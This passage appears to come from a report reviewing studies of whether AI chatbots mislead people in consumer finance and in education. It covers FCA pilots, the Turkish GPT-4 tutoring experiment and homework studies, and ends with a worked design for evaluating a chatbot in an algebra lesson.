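In the first, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, wrote simple definitions of financial terms, with examples. The best definitions were at the reading level of a 9- or 10-year-old, compared with 14 to 16 for the human-written originals. FCA staff rated the new definitions for accuracy, misinformation, jargon and the quality of the examples. The main report says that over 90% of responses from both models scored at least 4 out of 5 on every criterion. The annexes, *Money talks* (2025), show lower figures for some versions. With one set of instructions, only 82% of GPT-4's definitions scored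 at least 4 for accuracy.

Some examples implied that something always happens when it happens only sometimes, such as a lender seizing the car when a borrower defaults on a car loan. "Your policy covers water damage" could lead readers to overgeneralise in the same way. Automated scores for readability and similarity to the originals were barely related to the staff's overall ratings. No consumers read the definitions, so the pilot shows that LLMs can simplify text, but not that people understood it better.

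In the second pilot, an experiment, 9,305 UK adults chose one of four types of savings account for someone who could save £200 a month, wouldn't need the money for a year, and wanted the best interest rate in cash. The right choice was a regular saver account. One group could read a page of human-written questions and answers, another could also open a chatbot, and the third had only the chatbot. The table applies the reported differences to the first group's scores.

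| | Q&A page | Q&A page and chatbot | Chatbot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right account | 49% | 48% | 37% |
| Comprehension of savings accounts | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Comprehension of compound interest | 87% | 88% | 86% |

People who had only the chatbot were much worse at choosing an account, although they scored almost as high on comprehension. In the Q&A group, 92% could tell an easy access account from a regular saver, but only 49% saw that the regular saver fitted the case.

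The comprehension questions may also have been too easy. About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance, yet the group still averaged 83% on the savings account questions. Many people could presumably have answered without help, but the experiment couldn't measure how many because it had no group without guidance.

Despite their results, the groups with a chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future. In the FCA's credit-decision experiment, participants' confidence similarly rose while their judgement got worse.

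The quarter who saw no guidance explain part of the drop in correct choices. But participants who used the chatbot also chose worse than the Q&A groups, even though they were probably more interested in the subject than average. Ahmed and colleagues suspect the presentation was partly to blame, but the wording also differed, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The experiment is also weak evidence about today's chatbots, because participants could pick only from three follow-up questions with prepared answers. People who can ask their own questions, such as "which one suits me?", might do much better.

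### What people say about AI and money

For the FCA, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a bank account in April 2026. Yonder's *AI Consumer Research* mostly reports attitudes and what people said they did. It found that 57% of all respondents trusted AI tools to explain things clearly, but only 16% trusted them to avoid giving misleading information. Many people therefore seem to know that a clear answer can mislead, though this doesn't show that they would notice when one does.

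Insurance was the most popular of five proposed uses. Of those asked about it, 46% said they would probably or definitely use an AI that reviewed their policies and suggested changes. If the AI could also renew or switch policies by itself within rules they had set, 24% said they would use it. A customer who told this kind of AI to keep costs down could lose her cover for gradual leaks without reading about the change, unless her rules mentioned leaks.

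Depending on the product, 62% to 80% of people who had used AI when shopping for financial products said they had compared its advice with other sources. These answers don't show what people compared. The homeowner could have checked the chatbot's answer against the insurer's website, found "water damage" in a list of benefits and felt reassured.

One question did test respondents' knowledge of what they could do if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal route for complaint. The share was similar (39%) among people who already used AI for their finances, the group most likely to act on a chatbot's advice. However, 41% of this group chose at least one protection that doesn't exist, compared with 21% of all respondents. Yonder didn't test whether people understood any advice or policy.

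### When an insurance agent sees the suggestion first

Sometimes the AI's suggestion goes to a professional who advises the customer, and the customer never sees it. Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2020) studied this arrangement in *Managing Intelligence*. Their setting was a private American exchange where human agents help retirees choose a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the government's health insurance. In the Medicare drug-plan trial, the patients used the tool themselves.

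The AI predicted each customer's medical costs from age, sex and prescriptions, using a machine learning model built on the insurance claims of about 1.2 million people. It then calculated what the customer would pay under each plan, scored the plans out of 100 and coloured them green, yellow or red. Few agents used the tool consistently in 2015. By 2017 the exchange had built it into the agents' software, trained them and required them to request a recommendation for every customer.

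Gruber and colleagues compared about 31,000 enrolments in 2015 with about 28,000 in 2017. In 2015, customers chose plans that would cost them an average of $1,260 more than their cheapest option. Even with an agent's help, they gave a dollar of premium six to seven times as much weight as a dollar of out-of-pocket costs. In 2017, customers weighted the two almost equally. The researchers estimate that choices improved by $278 on average. Calls were about a fifth shorter, and the weakest agents improved most.

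The score ignored which doctors a plan let customers see, but agents and their customers gave the breadth of this network about as much weight as before. Most insurers' brands had much less influence on their choices. The exception was Kaiser Permanente, which runs its own hospitals and clinics. Customers stopped choosing Kaiser if it was much more expensive for them than other plans, but still chose it if they would lose little by doing so. The agents seem to have relied on the score appropriately, whereas a member of the public might not have known that it left out doctors.

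The evidence for the savings has some weaknesses. The exchange randomly assigned customers to agents but didn't randomly assign which agents used the AI tool, so the estimate depends on comparing two years. Only 305 agents worked in both years, and the training may have helped even without the tool. The researchers also valued the plans using the tool's own cost predictions, so choices that followed its advice would tend to look better even if those predictions were wrong. All four researchers hold stakes in Picwell, the company that makes the tool.

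Customers' later choices are a more independent check. Those who enrolled in a plan the tool hadn't recommended were more than twice as likely to switch the following year. Random assignment also let the researchers compare agents, and customers whose agents tended to choose higher-scoring plans switched less often. But agents who choose better plans may also explain them better, which could itself prevent disappointment.

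The agents' bonuses didn't depend on which plan a customer chose. Gruber and colleagues note that brokers' commissions often vary between insurers, so a broker might share the AI's suggestion with a customer only when the suggested plan pays a high commission.

The study measured which plans people bought but not whether they knew what was in them. An agent may know that a plan excludes a customer's doctor and fail to mention it, especially on a shorter call. An evaluation of such a tool would have to test the agent on what the score leaves out, then phone the customer a few days later to ask which doctors she can see and what a hospital stay would cost her.

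## Misleading output in education

A student who asks a chatbot to solve 5*x* − 3 = 2*x* + 9 does not need the answer itself. Her teacher set the equation so that she would learn to solve others like it, and a correct answer can defeat this purpose if she copies it. Evaluators can judge advice to patients and policyholders by what those people do next, but a student's worksheet is much weaker evidence of what she learned, because the chatbot may have done all the work.

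Inaccurate or incomplete help can also be good. Many teachers tell beginners to move a term such as 2*x* to the other side of an equation and change its sign. The actual step is to subtract 2*x* from both sides, but the shortcut gives the right result. A tutor who only asks a student how she could get rid of the 2*x* is leaving out the answer on purpose. A test that scored only the accuracy and completeness of the text could penalise both kinds of help.

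The shortcut of moving a term across the equals sign and changing its sign becomes misleading if a student also applies it to coefficients. Given 3*x* = 12, she might move the 3 across, change its sign and get 12 − 3 = 9 instead of 4, which leaves her with a false belief about the subject. Help can also mislead her about her own ability, for instance if she reads ten clear solutions and thinks she could have written them. Or it can deprive her of practice by doing the work she would have learned from. Evaluators need a different measurement for each of these three problems.

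| Harm | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| False belief about the subject | Unaided questions on which a particular mistake gives a recognisable wrong answer, such as 9 |
| False belief about her own ability | Her estimate of her score, compared with her actual score |
| Lost practice | Unaided test scores, compared with those of students who practised without AI |

It is debatable whether help that deprives a student of practice is misleading, since lost practice isn't a false belief. It depends on whether the student would choose the same help if she were well informed. A student who copies an answer because she has a bus to catch, and knows she won't learn from it, may stand by that choice. A student who copies because she thinks reading a solution is as good as working it out probably wouldn't if she knew the effect on her exam results. Evaluators can't tell these two students apart from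 test scores, so they also have to ask students what they think they have learned.

### GPT-4 in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured both in a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. A journal published the results in 2025, but the experiment ran in autumn 2023 and used GPT-4, now several generations old.

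About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem tested the same concept as one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to do well both with the AI's help and without it.

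The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups for the practice part:

- The control group had only their notes and textbook.
- The GPT Base group also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Its instructions contained the problem and told it to help the student solve it.
- The GPT Tutor group had a chatbot whose instructions also contained the correct solution, common mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to them. It was to give hints and never the full solution.

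The table shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

| | Control | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam, without help | 32 | 27 | 32 |

In relative terms, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, a difference of about five points, and the GPT Tutor group did no better or worse than the control group. Someone who looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both tools were very successful.

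After each exam, the students rated how much they had learned and how well they thought they had done. The GPT Base group gave about the same ratings as the control group, so they didn't notice that they had done worse. The GPT Tutor group thought they had done better than the control group, but they hadn't. Even taking the exam did not correct these impressions. Both groups were willing to give up more exam time than the control group in return for an AI's help. But the students rated themselves on scales such as "Very Poorly" to "Excellent", which can't show by how many points they overestimated their scores.

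GPT Base made many mistakes, so the lower exam scores might have come from false beliefs about mathematics. The earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tests this explanation. The researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its answers and miscalculated in 8%. Students did much worse in practice on the problems it tended to get wrong. If they had learned its wrong methods, they should also have done worse on the matching exam problems, but the researchers found no significant sign of this.

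They conclude that students mainly used GPT Base as a "crutch" and practiced less. The messages support this, since the students often just asked for the answer or pasted in the question. With GPT Tutor, they sent more messages, and by the fourth session they most often started by suggesting their own answer.

This is probably right, but the evidence for it is less precise than the main result. According to the same analysis, students would still have lost about 3.5 points in the exam if GPT Base had made no mistakes. That is most of the loss, but it isn't significantly different from zero, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that copying only correct answers would have done harm.

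It also can't show which feature of GPT Tutor prevented the loss. GPT Tutor withheld solutions, but it also had correct solutions and the teachers' knowledge of typical mistakes to work from. A fourth group, using a version that could give answers like GPT Base but had GPT Tutor's correct solutions, would have separated the effect of withholding solutions from the effect of having correct ones. Because the exam came straight after the practice, nobody knows whether the differences lasted.

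### When students learned more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a different result with 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students in half the computer labs could use GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Everyone then took a test, and a week later took a longer test and wrote another essay, all without help.

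On the first test, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which scored 56.3%. A week later, they were 3.9 points ahead of the control group's 50.0%, but this difference was only borderline significant. Some of the first gain may come from cheating. Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, and the researchers estimate that this explains about a fifth of the gain. They saw no violations in the second session.

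The difference in tasks may explain much of the contrast with the Turkish results. These students were learning unfamiliar facts and concepts, and most of those who used AI asked it for explanations. The Turkish students were practising a skill, and the quickest way to finish was to ask for the answer.

Contractor and Reyes also read the students' conversations with the chatbot. They classified 61% of the AI users as working with the AI, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. In the first session, the students who had it do the work submitted by far the best essays, 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, without AI, the same students wrote slightly worse essays than the control group. This fits the idea of lost practice, but these were only about six people, and they chose how to use the AI.

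The students' beliefs also differed from those of the students in Turkey. Those who had used AI scored better than the control group but did not rate their knowledge of the topic higher. At the end, the researchers asked everyone how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their score on the second test. The AI group's average estimate was 3.0 percentage points, close to the measured 3.9. The control group, which hadn't used AI for the task, greatly overestimated the effect, at 25.5 points.

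In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains for students preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Students took a pre-test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and then took a post-test with different questions. The AI planned the lesson and wrote the practice problems itself. Because students took the post-test at the end of the session, it doesn't show what they would remember on the day of the real exam.

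### Homework over two and a half years

These experiments gave students a fixed time to learn, whereas students at home can use AI to finish sooner. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a Chinese county, where the share using AI rose from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025. They compared the change in students' results after the students started using AI with the change over the same months for students who never used it.

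After six months, AI users' homework scores were 18% higher, and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. The losses reached 24% in high school entrance exams and 18% in university entrance exams, but only after about two years. If this is right, a trial that lasts a few weeks would miss most of the damage.

The loss was concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework faster than the fastest students without AI and got high marks. AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users did about as well in exams. This suggests that students who save time by using AI miss out on practice.

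However, these students chose for themselves whether to use AI. Some may have started using a chatbot for homework as they lost interest in school, in which case their exam results would have fallen anyway. The students also reported their own start dates. The estimated loss in the monthly exams is 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for an effect on learning. The researchers explain that averaging across subjects narrows the spread of students' scores, which inflates this figure. Within single subjects, the loss is about half as large, but still several times the loss in the Turkish experiment. The direction of the effect is plausible, but a randomised trial is needed to confirm its size.

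### A month of judging the news

People can also practise a skill with AI outside school. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether talking to a chatbot about suspicious news teaches people to spot it by themselves. Participants came online three times, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Each time they did the following:

1. They judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake.
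2. They discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged them again.
3. They judged new items without the chatbot.

With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average. But on the new items, participants were 15.3 percentage points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. They became worse at recognising fake items, while their accuracy on real ones hardly changed.

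Another of the study's measurements casts doubt on whether AI erodes people's judgement, though the study will probably often be quoted as evidence that it does. Participants had not used the chatbot for two weeks before the first step of each session, so their accuracy in that step is a better guide to lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The larger drop appeared only right after people had used the chatbot. Rani and colleagues suggest short-term dependence or tiredness as possible reasons.

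The study also had no group that judged the news for a month without AI. Such a group might have become worse too, out of boredom or because the later items were harder, so the study can't isolate AI's effect on people's skill. The sample was small. Of the 105 people the researchers recruited, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, which left 67. They judged only a few items per session, from a pool of 49. The researchers had removed six other items that the chatbot got wrong, so the 21-point gain is probably larger than people would get with real-world news.

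The clearest finding is that after three sessions with a chatbot that explained its reasoning, participants had not improved at doing the task without it. Yet 18 of the 67 began as sceptics and by week 4 credited the chatbot with teaching them. One said it had taught them to cross-reference credible sources. The study reports the drop in accuracy only for all participants together, so some of these 18 may have learned something, but the group's scores give little support for their confidence.

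Asking guiding questions may be a better approach. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to be less accurate during the conversation when the chatbot asked such questions, but more accurate afterwards on new fake items. The researchers tested many conversational strategies and assigned none of them at random, so this result could be due to chance.

### AI that explains and AI that does the work

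Results this varied make single studies a poor basis for general conclusions. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford SCALE review published in November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues looked for studies that could show AI's causal effects. Their repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education at the end of June 2026, and 52 of them met the standard, up from 20 in the previous edition. Many of the others are descriptive studies or reviews that didn't set out to test causes, so exclusion doesn't necessarily mean a paper is bad. An LLM did the first round of screening and may have rejected some papers that met the standard.

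Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use consistently improves learning. In one experiment they cite on using AI to produce work, 85 Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation, some with ChatGPT and some without. The ChatGPT group reported spending 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the others, but scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

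The working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* found a way to detect lost practice without an experiment. On an American mathematics platform, students can easily paste text problems into a chatbot, but not problems that involve graphs. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of solving text problems fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. FutureEd notes that the paper has not yet settled how much students use AI or how much harm it does.

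Results for AI that explains are mixed. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 students whose teachers used a guided AI tutor in half their mathematics lessons gained about a quarter of a standard deviation over eight weeks. But among 6,997 American middle-school students, adding an AI tutor to a practice platform produced no significant overall improvement on a delayed test. The positive results that researchers rechecked mostly held for three days to a week, so there is little evidence about effects over a whole school year.

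The November edition of Stanford SCALE's review also adds an experiment in which GPT-5 gave 199 American college students feedback on their work. Students who immediately got the right answer with an explanation scored higher afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints, although the students given hints felt more encouraged and more independent. This result complicates the lesson that many people drew from Turkey, that a good tutor withholds the answer. The previous edition, from March 2026, had said that tools with such guardrails showed more promise than general-purpose ones. Hints may help only if they are good, and the hints in Turkey drew on what teachers knew about their students' mistakes.

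In many of these studies, students decided whether to ask for explanations or finished work, and keener students may have asked for more explanations. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that avoid this problem because researchers randomly steered some learners towards using the same AI as a tutor. Those learners' later scores rose in four of the six, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. This is fairly good evidence that the type of use matters. But evaluators can't tell how a student used the AI from its answer alone, since one student may study a worked solution line by line while another copies it.

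### A test for one algebra lesson

Suppose a school wants to know whether a chatbot misleads students in a lesson on equations such as 5*x* − 3 = 2*x* + 9. The evaluator could extend the design of *StudentBench* with a delayed test and a self-estimate:

1. **Pre-test.** Students solve ten equations without help. Anyone who gets nearly all of them right has little room to improve, so the evaluator leaves them out.
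2. **Practice.** Everyone works on new equations for 40 minutes. Chance decides whether they use a chatbot that gives full solutions on request, a chatbot that gives one hint at a time, or only a textbook.
3. **Self-estimate.** Students put the chatbot or book away and predict how many of the next ten equations they will solve.
4. **Immediate test.** They solve ten new equations without help. A few are like 3*x* = 12, where an answer of 9 reveals the overstretched shortcut.
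5. **Delayed transfer test.** Two weeks later, they get ten problems that require the same method in an unfamiliar form. For example, one taxi firm charges £3 plus £2 a mile and another £9 plus 50p a mile, and students have to find the distance at which both cost the same (4 miles).

The self-estimate has to come before the immediate test, because students who have just struggled with ten equations will lower their estimates. The average scores out of ten might look like this:

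| | Textbook | Full solutions | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-test | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Practice | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted score on immediate test | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Immediate test | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Delayed transfer test | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The chatbot's full solutions misled students about their ability. Students who received them expected to solve eight equations but solved five, while the textbook group predicted its score correctly. Without the textbook group, the overestimate could not be attributed to the chatbot, because students may overestimate themselves whatever they practise with. The students with full solutions also lost practice, scoring one point lower than the textbook group at first and two points lower after two weeks.

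An evaluator who stopped after the immediate test would have judged the hints a failure, but the students who received them did best two weeks later. These students also predicted their first score correctly, so the hints did not mislead them about their ability.

Now suppose the students with full solutions had scored the same 5 and 2 but had predicted a 5. The solutions would have taught them less than the textbook without giving them a false idea of what they could do. This looks like ineffective teaching, unless the solutions also taught them something false about algebra.

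To check for false beliefs about algebra, the evaluator counts particular wrong answers. If 30% of the students with full solutions solve 3*x* = 12 and get 9, compared with 10% of the textbook group, the chatbot's explanations have probably misled some of them, even if the two groups have the same average score. If the mistake is equally common in all groups and was just as common in the pre-test, the chatbot only failed to correct it. The pre-test should therefore include such equations.

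A single class is too small for this test. The loss in the Turkish exam was about a fifth of a standard deviation, and a difference of that size among 25 students would be indistinguishable from chance variation. If classmates might share the chatbot's answers, the evaluator also has to assign whole classes to each group, as Bastani and colleagues did.

The remaining students learned less and knew it. To find out whether they would have chosen differently if well informed, the evaluator can show them all three groups' results before the next lesson and let them pick a form of help. If most of those who had full solutions now pick the hints, they had probably underestimated how much copying would reduce their learning, and the chatbot misled them in the wider sense. If they pick full solutions again because they want to finish early, it didn't. The school could still remove the full solutions,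 since it doesn't normally let fourteen-year-olds decide whether to learn algebra.
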